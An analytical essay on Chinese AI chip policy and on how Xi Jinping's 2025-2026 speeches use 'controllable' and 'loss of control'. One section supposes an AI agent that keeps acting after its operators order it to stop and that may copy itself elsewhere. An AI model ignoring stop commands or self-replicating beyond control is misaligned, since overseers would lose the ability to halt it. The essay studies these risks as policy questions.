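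The CAC did not say it had found a back door. Its concern about location tracking had some basis, since a bill before the US Congress would have required location checks on controlled chips, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring such checks to catch smugglers. But these proposals for future chips do not show that the H20 already had the feature, and location reporting does not necessarily allow remote shutdown. The CAC attributed its claim about remote shutdown to unnamed experts.

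The accusations correspond closely to the user's rights over data and equipment in the 2018 standard, but the CAC did not mention the danger that the right to choose a product addresses.

| Danger | Raised in the CAC's statement? | Who would act | Right of the user at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip reports where it is | Yes | Nvidia, perhaps because US law requires it | Control of data |
| Someone abroad shuts the chip down | Yes | Nvidia, or the US government through it | Control of the product |
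| Deliveries stop | No | The US government | Choice of product |

Only the last of these had demonstrably happened, when the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April. The CAC may have left it out because the laws it cited, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, give it power over product flaws but not American trade policy. Officials may also have wanted Chinese companies to buy fewer H20s for commercial reasons. Geopolitechs notes that scepticism about the chip had grown in China after American officials publicly described it as outdated and said that selling it would slow Huawei's growth. Chinese officials who believed these statements had a reason to discourage purchases even if the chip was secure.

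A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Even if Nvidia had ignored a known security flaw, the fine under the Cybersecurity Law would have been trivial for a company of its size. Informal pressure on its customers mattered much more. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported in August that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had advised people in key confidential posts to use domestically developed, controllable chips. By December 2026, the CAC had apparently not published evidence of a back door, announced that it was satisfied with Nvidia's answers, or opened a formal review like the one Micron failed.

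### Limits on foreign AI chips

In November 2025 the government reportedly went beyond advice and required new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. A private company in a northwestern province had to suspend a data centre that it had planned to equip with Nvidia chips.

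Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who did not identify the agency behind the order or know whether it covered the whole country. The order could affect many data centres, because most in China have received some state funding. The database Global Trade Alert lists the measure as in force, but its entry was last updated on the day of the Reuters report. No public text of the order seems to have appeared since, so its status in late 2026 is uncertain.

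The restrictions on Nvidia's stronger H200 chip are better documented. The US government eased its licensing policy for the chip in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then became the main obstacle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten companies had that allowance, the US limit would total a million chips. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000, according to an earlier report by The Information.

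By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

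Beijing's rationing of H200s suggests that it was more worried about dependence than about back doors. Officials reportedly allowed companies to buy limited numbers of H200s for training new models, where Chinese chips were weakest, but wanted them to prioritise Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). A back door would be at least as harmful in a training cluster, which holds a company's most valuable work. The rationing makes more sense as an attempt to give Chinese chipmakers every order they could handle and import the rest. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, by October 2026, so private companies evidently did not think that chips were forbidden simply for being foreign.

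### Dependence in chips, software and models

In April 2025, Xi called for an "independent and controllable" AI system of hardware and software. China is closer to this goal in some parts of AI technology than in others. *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a July 2025 study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, separates chips, the software frameworks that developers use to build models, and the models themselves. The state spends most on chips, leaves frameworks largely to big technology companies, and gives model developers less direct support.

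MERICS estimated that Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20s in China in 2024, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips. Directly comparable figures for 2026 are lacking, but Nvidia said in late 2025 that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to zero. It later recovered some sales, selling $2.4 billion of H200s and similar chips in a single quarter of 2026, before the halt in November.

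The technical gap has lasted longer than Nvidia's dominance in sales. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. It also reports that the most advanced Chinese models were still trained largely on hardware in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import. Chinese companies used this hardware through partners abroad. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

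Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting a very large number of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips so that they work almost like a single computer. Graylin thinks this is a viable but expensive way to train models, and less useful for lowering the cost of running them. In a sign of progress, the Chinese company Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. But Triolo expected developers with dependable access to Nvidia chips to keep using them for their most important training runs until Huawei's system was proven.

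Chinese chips also depend on foreign technology. According to MERICS, SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make advanced 7-nanometre-class chips in 2025. Chinese designers relied on Western design software, and China could not yet produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chinese contacts at the Shanghai conference thought the country was about five years from a usable version of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip.

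The hardest software to replace is CUDA, which programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips. Most developers have written their code for it, and moving that code to Huawei's alternative, CANN, takes time. MERICS reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips still crashed at random and that code written for one generation might need major changes for the next. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow also began in American companies, and Chinese developers preferred them to Huawei's MindSpore. A search for MindSpore on a Chinese code-sharing site gave 684 results, compared with more than 10,000 each for the other two. Depending on these frameworks is less dangerous than depending on foreign chips, because they are open source and the US government would struggle to withdraw them.

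China relies on foreign suppliers least for AI models. By 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese developers had strong models, many of which anyone could download. Open-source software already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several kinds of Huawei system, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Press reports in July said Beijing was even considering limits on exports of its best models.

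| Layer | Chinese position | What the US government could still cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About two generations behind in mid-2026 | New chips, computing abroad, and equipment for Chinese chip factories |
| Software frameworks | Chinese alternatives exist, but developers mostly prefer American ones | Nvidia's own software and its updates, but hardly any open-source code |
| Models | Strong Chinese models, many free to download | Very little for finished models, but the computing power to train their successors |

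An American embargo would therefore threaten the training of new models more than the use of existing ones. It would have little effect on a hospital that has downloaded a Chinese model and runs it on Huawei chips, but it might seriously harm the company that trained the model.

### The American rule on remote access

BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule, effective 19 November 2026, to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia,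 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

BIS measures computing power as total processing performance, and sets the threshold at 12 million for a data centre or a group of linked ones. An H200 has a total processing performance of roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A data centre in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H200s to a start-up in Beijing would exceed it, even if the chips were split between two linked buildings. If the data centre was already providing the service before the rule came out, it would have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

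China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that the measures interfered with normal trade and disrupted semiconductor supply chains. The rule also exposed a weakness in Beijing's own approach. In August, Chinese officials had reportedly required companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, which limited imports but left the chips more exposed to American rules. Chips already in China would keep working after an export ban, but a foreign data center operator can cut off a Chinese customer by ending the rental contract, without needing a back door in the chips.

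### What replacement costs and what it protects

China's restrictions on foreign AI chips have helped raise their prices. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan on the unofficial market. American controls caused part of the shortage, but Beijing was also withholding permission for 600,000 H200s that Chinese companies wanted.

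Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes up time that engineers could spend improving the models. Several people at the Shanghai conference argued that the shortage harms safety too, because a company short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on testing. They were criticising American controls, which they had an interest in getting lifted. But if the argument is sound, it applies equally to chips that Beijing keeps out, and protecting the supply chain may leave developers knowing less about how their models behave.

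But the danger of a cut-off is real. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in 2025, allowed them again, and then restricted computing abroad in 2026. Nvidia's shipments of the H200 ended without a public explanation. A bank that runs its models on Huawei chips doesn't have to worry about these disruptions. Guaranteed orders may also help Chinese suppliers catch up, because suppliers learn from their customers' complaints, a point the consultant Han Lin made about software to the Wall Street Journal. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst whom Tao quotes, says that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks, so replacing foreign chips probably costs much less for inference than for training.

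The protection is incomplete because replacing Nvidia moves some of the dependence elsewhere. Chinese chipmakers still need foreign machines, and Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity, according to MERICS. A Chinese customer that drops Nvidia may end up relying on Huawei for chips, software and repairs. Under the 2018 standard, Huawei could abuse that position as easily as an American company could. The purchasing standard for operating systems addresses this by requiring support for several processor families, but there seems to be no similar requirement for AI chips.

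Replacing foreign AI chips looks worthwhile for government offices and critical services, which mostly need to run existing models reliably. The case is weaker for companies training frontier models, where the state would be accepting a sure loss of performance now to avoid a later loss that may never happen. The rationing of H200s suggests that Chinese officials recognized this difference.

### Whether a Chinese chip makes a model easier to stop

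Replacing a foreign chip does very little for control over the AI system. Suppose a logistics company in Hangzhou uses an AI agent to book trucks, and the agent keeps making bookings after its operators tell it to stop. If the company moves the same model from Nvidia chips to Huawei chips, the agent will behave almost exactly as before, because its behaviour comes from its training and the software around it. The chip only does the arithmetic, and the company can cut the power to the machine whichever chip is in it.

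The location of a chip matters more than its maker in such an emergency. The company can unplug an American chip in its own building, but it would have to ask a foreign landlord to unplug one in Malaysia. Moving computing back to China can therefore help stop a system, even if every chip is American. It would not help if the agent had already copied itself elsewhere. Software that lets a model run on many kinds of chip protects users from an embargo, but it also gives a runaway copy more machines to run on.

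A domestic chip could make an AI system more controllable if its maker built in a way to halt it. A regulator could, for example, ask Huawei to put the circuit breakers that TC260's framework recommends into its hardware, though there is no sign that Beijing has done so. If the mechanism could be triggered remotely, it would closely resemble the remote shutdown that the CAC accused Nvidia of having. A Chinese customer could reasonably object to it on the same grounds, because it would give whoever held the switch more control over the AI system while leaving a customer without it less control over the chip.

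## Xi Jinping's AI speeches of 2025 and 2026

At a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, the first on AI since 2018, Xi Jinping discussed China's dependence on foreign technology and the dangers of AI in separate parts of his speech, using a different phrase for each. Outsiders know the speech only from Xinhua's summary. His July 2026 speech in Shanghai is easier to study because he gave it in public and the government released the full text in Chinese and English.

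### Two phrases in the April 2025 summary

Xinhua's Chinese summary has six paragraphs on what Xi told the Politburo. In the second, on core technology, Xi calls for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, and for a system of AI hardware and software that is 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"). In the fifth, on risk, he calls for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控 ("secure, reliable and controllable").

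| | Core-technology paragraph | Risk paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 自主可控 | 安全、可靠、可控 |
| What the phrase describes | A system of basic AI hardware and software | AI |
| Problem | Core technologies that China has yet to master | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Remedy | Research on chips and basic software | Laws, ethical rules, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

To carry out the first instruction, an official might pay engineers in Hefei to adapt a software library to Huawei's chips. To carry out the second, the same official might require hospitals to report AI accidents within a day. Neither measure would achieve the other's aim. Swapping the phrases in Xi's speeches would therefore have changed the meaning, because ethical rules and accident reports do not end anyone's dependence on a foreign supplier.

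The summary of the 2025 Politburo session contains the standard phrase for independence and, three paragraphs later, a different phrase for risk. Chinese officials repeat set phrases with great care, so the change is unlikely to be accidental, and it is strong evidence that the two phrases have different meanings. The summary of the 2018 session also kept innovation and risk apart, but it contained only the risk phrase, which left open the possibility that "controllable" covered dependence as well.

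CSET's English translation obscures some of this. It renders 自主可控 as "autonomously controllable", which wrongly suggests machine autonomy. It also omits a sentence in which Xi admits that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies. Xi next demands that China face up to gaps. In the Chinese these are clearly technological gaps, but without the omitted sentence they could be almost any kind, including gaps in safety.

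Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, argued in a DigiChina forum on the session that the call for independent hardware and software was a direct response to American policy and to what the leadership probably saw as an existential threat from falling behind. He cited the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule on chip exports that the Trump administration scrapped the following month. The summary of the session does not mention the United States or export controls, but it lists high-end chips, which Washington was withholding, first among core technologies. Triolo is therefore probably right that American policy made the call more urgent. His argument is less persuasive if he means that the controls created the demand, because Chinese leaders had wanted "independent and controllable" equipment since 2003, nineteen years before the first American restrictions on AI chips.

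Triolo's reading is about the second paragraph of the summary and is compatible with almost any view of the fifth. Another contributor, Kevin Neville, combined the two topics by listing "controllability" with "self-reliance" among signs of mounting pressure on China, including pressure from semiconductor controls. This describes 自主可控 well, but as a description of the risk paragraph it would merge two topics that the summary keeps separate.

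### What the contrast leaves open

The opinions of 2003 and the bank rules of 2014 had already paired 安全可控 with 自主可控, and both phrases then concerned suppliers. The contrast between the phrases in 2025 therefore shows that "secure, reliable and controllable" did not mean the same as "free of foreign dependence", but it does not by itself show that Xi was worried about losing control of AI systems. The evidence for that has to come from the rest of the risk paragraph, which is short and quite general.

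Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted in the DigiChina forum that Xi named no specific technology or danger. An early-warning system could watch for an AI agent that ignores its operators, for deepfakes, or for signs that the US government was about to stop another shipment of chips.

The content sense is harder to rule out here than the supply-chain sense. As Wagner and Zhou observed, China's AI regulations at the time dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, so officials who heard a call for faster lawmaking might have expected more rules of that kind. Emergency response is better suited to accidents than to banned writing, but Chinese officials may also regard a fast-spreading political rumour as an emergency.

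The forum's contributors also disagreed about how worried Xi was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the remark about unprecedented risks was Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date, and he expected regulation to follow soon. Wagner and Zhou agreed that the leadership had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual. But they concluded that Xi had amplified China's existing approach without changing its direction. They pointed to similar monitoring and emergency mechanisms in earlier texts, including the 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan.

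The Chinese wording favours Wagner and Zhou. Xi describes the opportunities of AI as 前所未有 and its risks as 前所未遇. The two expressions differ by one character, and translators reasonably use the same English word for both. The parallel phrasing gives the risks no more emphasis than the opportunities. Singer's claim also holds better for the published summaries than for the speeches, because the fuller extracts from 2018 include Stephen Hawking's warning about AI.

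Singer found a second sign of change in Xi's statement that AI can be an international public good, and traced it to a 2024 statement by scientists at the International Dialogue on AI Safety in Venice. Xi may have borrowed the idea from them, but he had already called a future Chinese Covid vaccine a global public good in 2020. In the summary, the remark introduces a passage about helping developing countries build their technical capacity, with no mention of shared work on safety.

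Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed despite how much the technology had changed. The summary of the Politburo session does not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo, is best known for work on computer vision. Toner added that the summary offered only a brief glimpse of the leadership's thinking.

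### What Xinhua left out in January 2026

On 30 January 2026, Yu Xiaohui of the research academy CAICT gave the Politburo a lecture on "future industries", the official term for technologies not yet mature enough to support large markets. In Xinhua's summary, available in English as CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi tells officials to "guard against related risks" but gives no examples.

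Xi had in fact given three. The party's theory journal *Qiushi* printed the whole speech as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). The issue came out on 1 June, according to the People's Daily article *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026). In the full Chinese text, Xi calls for the same systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response as in April 2025. He says officials should prepare for new kinds of risk such as 技术失控 ("technology getting out of control"), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

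Xinhua's editors had thus reduced a warning about loss of control to two vague words, 相关风险 ("related risks"), and outsiders had to wait four months to read the warning itself. The April 2025 speech may have contained something similar. This can't be confirmed without the full text, but the summary of that speech names no specific danger, which is only weak evidence that Xi had none in mind.

The January warning was about future industries in general, not specifically AI. Party and cabinet guidelines issued that October list these industries as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks. An engineered microbe that escaped from a factory would be technology out of control, as would a robot that ignored a stop command.

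### The Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi applied the term to AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was the first time he had attended in person, according to the Deutsche Welle report *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). The official English text of the speech is *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026). Xi made four recommendations to other countries, about open innovation, risk, respect for different civilisations and global governance.

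The recommendation on risk opens with 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, which the official translation gives as "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable". The last four characters, 安全可控, are the older procurement phrase. Xi then says that AI should be a trusted tool for humanity, and asks governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, prevent abuse and keep AI always under human control. The Chinese wording of the last request, 始终处于人类控制之下, is nearly the same as that of the 2021 ethical norms.

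TC260 adopted Xi's opening words unchanged as the guiding principle of its third safety framework, released two months later. The older phrase therefore most likely entered the framework from a speech about AI risks rather than from the committee's earlier work on IT products.

Later in the speech, Xi used the longer formula when he turned to China's own record. He said China was improving its laws and ethical principles to ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控, so that AI, which he compared to a fine horse, would run both fast and steadily. The official English version, "safe, secure and controllable", translates 安全 twice, as "safe" and "secure", and omits 可靠 ("reliable"). The speech uses both the short and long formulas to describe AI, as the 2019 governance principles did.

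Near the end of the Chinese text, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures for preventing 失控 ("loss of control"). The official English version weakens the link between the speed and the danger by referring separately to AI "advancing at a staggering speed" and the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi does not describe what losing control would look like. Since the sentence is about the development of AI technology, he may have been thinking of the whole field advancing faster than regulators can keep up, as well as a single system escaping its operators.

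The phrase 自主可控 does not appear in the speech, but its absence is less significant than it would be in a Politburo summary. Xi was offering foreign guests open-source technology, training places and a new international organisation, so a demand for Chinese technological independence would not have suited the occasion.

Xi raised the politics of supply under the heading "secure and controllable". He ended his recommendation on risk by asking countries to jointly oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about American export controls. Xi's request begins with 同时 ("at the same time") and concerns the conduct of governments, so it adds a second topic and does not explain what controllable AI is. But risk and the politics of supply are closer together here than they were in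 April 2025.

### The same remedies in four texts

The party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the guidelines of 9 October 2026 to promote "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for economic growth that comes from advanced technology. The tenth item, on spreading AI through the economy, puts the technology goals and the language on risk even closer together. It calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology and for a better supply of computing power, and its last sentence repeats the risk formula of April 2025 word for word.

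The paragraph break that had separated core technology from risk is therefore gone. If this were the only text, placement would be weak evidence of two meanings. But the item on AI still covers the two topics in separate sentences, and the one calling for core technology does not use "controllable". The opening section of the guidelines uses 自主 ("independence") on its own, as a goal that officials must balance with openness.

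All four texts call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in that order, and each text gives a purpose for these measures.

| Text | Purpose of the monitoring, warning and emergency systems |
|---|---|
| Politburo summary, April 2025 | To ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable |
| Politburo speech, January 2026 | To prepare for technology getting out of control, breaches of ethics and misuse of data |
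| Shanghai speech, July 2026 | To strengthen security, prevent abuse and keep AI always under human control |
| Party and cabinet guidelines, October 2026 | To ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable |

Two of the texts use "controllable" where the other two use "human control" and "getting out of control". The simplest explanation is that 可控 ("controllable") in the risk formula is the opposite of 失控 ("out of control"). This supports the system sense better than the contrast with 自主可控 ("indigenous and controllable") does, because it indicates what the risk phrase includes as well as what it leaves out.

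There are two reasons for caution. First, the list of remedies is a set phrase that speechwriters may attach to any danger. Second, Xi's remarks in 2026 show how the leadership understood the formula by then, but the Politburo may have meant something looser by it in April 2025.

### Loss of control and alignment

Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS doubted that the Shanghai speech showed concern about misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a DigiChina forum on the conference, Arcesati wrote that "control" has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, but that its meaning has varied widely and includes political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. As far as Arcesati knew, the speech was the first in which Xi explicitly mentioned loss of control about AI in particular. But Arcesati thought that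 neither the speech nor other signals made it clear that Chinese leaders were worried about alignment.

The text supports this. Every remedy Xi lists controls AI from the outside, through laws, monitoring and emergency plans. He does not ask for research on how to give a system the right goals, or say that a system might deceive its testers.

The only sentence about AI's values is in a different recommendation, on civilisations. There Xi wants people to shape those values with "humanity's common values", a phrase he has promoted since 2015 as an alternative to Western talk of universal values. The surrounding sentences are about cultural diversity and mutual learning, so this one is closer to the content sense of control than to alignment, though it sounds like a call for alignment when read alone. Xi does not use 可控 there. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thought the promises of diversity would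 convince nobody that Beijing would set aside its political preferences. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting, for example, Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data and in traditional characters.

Arcesati read Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) as one possible hint of concern about flaws in model design. The hint is weaker than it looks, because Xi's words probably follow the categories of TC260's framework. That framework had counted chip embargoes among the inherent risks, and later put AI escaping human control, the nearest thing to misalignment, among the secondary ones.

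Arcesati also pointed to an essay published in the party's top theory journal the day before the speech, which seemed to favour a wider idea of human control that included preserving human judgement and power. A judge who signs every sentence that a program suggests would have lost control in this wider sense, even if the program does exactly what the court wants. Addressing this problem would require rules for judges rather than better shutdown switches.

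None of this shows that Chinese leaders dismiss the danger of misaligned AI. A government can fear losing control of AI systems without using researchers' terms for it, and TC260 had already described the danger in some detail. Arcesati suggested watching for faster technical research on safety. Beijing was also reportedly considering restrictions on China's best open models, but these would be harder to interpret, because officials might want them for safety or to stop know-how from leaking abroad. Their scope could help to distinguish the motives, since a limit only on foreign users would do little about a dangerous model running in China.

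### Technology barriers on the security minister's list

The best recent evidence against a clean division between safety and supply is an article on AI governance by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry deals with espionage and political threats. Chen wrote it for a magazine of the CAC, and the business outlet Caixin reported on it on 13 September 2026. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) says that Chen counted foreign restrictions on access to advanced technology among the security problems that AI brings.

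According to a Chinese summary on the finance site JRJ, the fourth of Chen's six headings covers entity lists (blacklists that restrict exports to named companies), technology controls, monopolised standards and closed ecosystems, which he accuses certain countries of using to split the AI supply chain. His remedies include more research on key AI technologies, including chips and software. The other five headings are political rumours and propaganda, automated hacking, espionage and data leaks, strain on laws and social governance, and changes in warfare.

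Chen therefore treats an embargo as a matter of AI 安全, the "secure" in "secure, reliable and controllable". An official who shared his view could read a concern about chips into the formula without giving 可控 ("controllable") any special meaning. Xi had taken a similar position in his 2019 speech on major risks. The separation of phrases in April 2025 is good evidence about "controllable" but much weaker evidence about how much "secure" covers.

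None of the six headings on Chen's list is about AI escaping human control, although Xi had raised the subject two months earlier. The nearest item concerns open-source AI agents known as "lobsters", which became very popular in China in the first half of 2026. Chen warns that someone could remotely take over the permissions these agents have on a user's device. As with servers and routers, the danger is an outsider gaining access to the machine, which could happen even if the agent itself is obedient.

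A security minister would be expected to write about spies and hostile forces, so the gap may reflect the division of labour in the Chinese government more than disagreement with Xi. Even so, Xi's wording had not displaced the older concerns. Chen proposed a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, similar to what Xi had asked for. If the Ministry of State Security helped design it, the platform might well focus on foreign intelligence services before runaway AI agents.

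### Whether the leadership's position had shifted

In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described the Shanghai speech as a subtle but meaningful change. Lu noted that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI, often in one dutiful reference. Xi made it prominent in Shanghai, and had also given it more attention a few days earlier at a national science and technology conference. Lu attributed the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier, which meant officials could no longer treat the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem. Lu added that a country that wanted to lead on AI governance had to show that it shared other countries' concerns.

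Lu's claim about placement is correct for the speeches. Risk came near the end of the 2018 summary and in the fifth of six paragraphs in April 2025, but it was the second of four recommendations in Shanghai. The setting partly explains the change, since the Shanghai event was also a high-level meeting on global AI governance, where guests expected to hear about risk. The October guidelines, which Chinese officials have to carry out, again put the formula in the last sentence of the item on AI. The earlier speech at the science conference supports Lu's claim better because its audience was domestic.

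The cause is harder to confirm. Xi did not mention in Shanghai how good Chinese models had become. The timing suggests that their progress may have played a part, because Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model as the conference opened, and the stronger language of April 2025 had followed DeepSeek's success that winter. But foreign models could have had the same effect. Chen writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in automated hacking, and models like these would alarm a government whether or not its own companies could match them.

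Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and whether action would follow, but thought it might give American and Chinese officials something to discuss in their planned dialogue on AI. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China was more definite, expecting more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. If the new tests measured whether a model stops when its operators tell it to, they would be much better evidence of concern about loss of control than the position of a paragraph in a speech.
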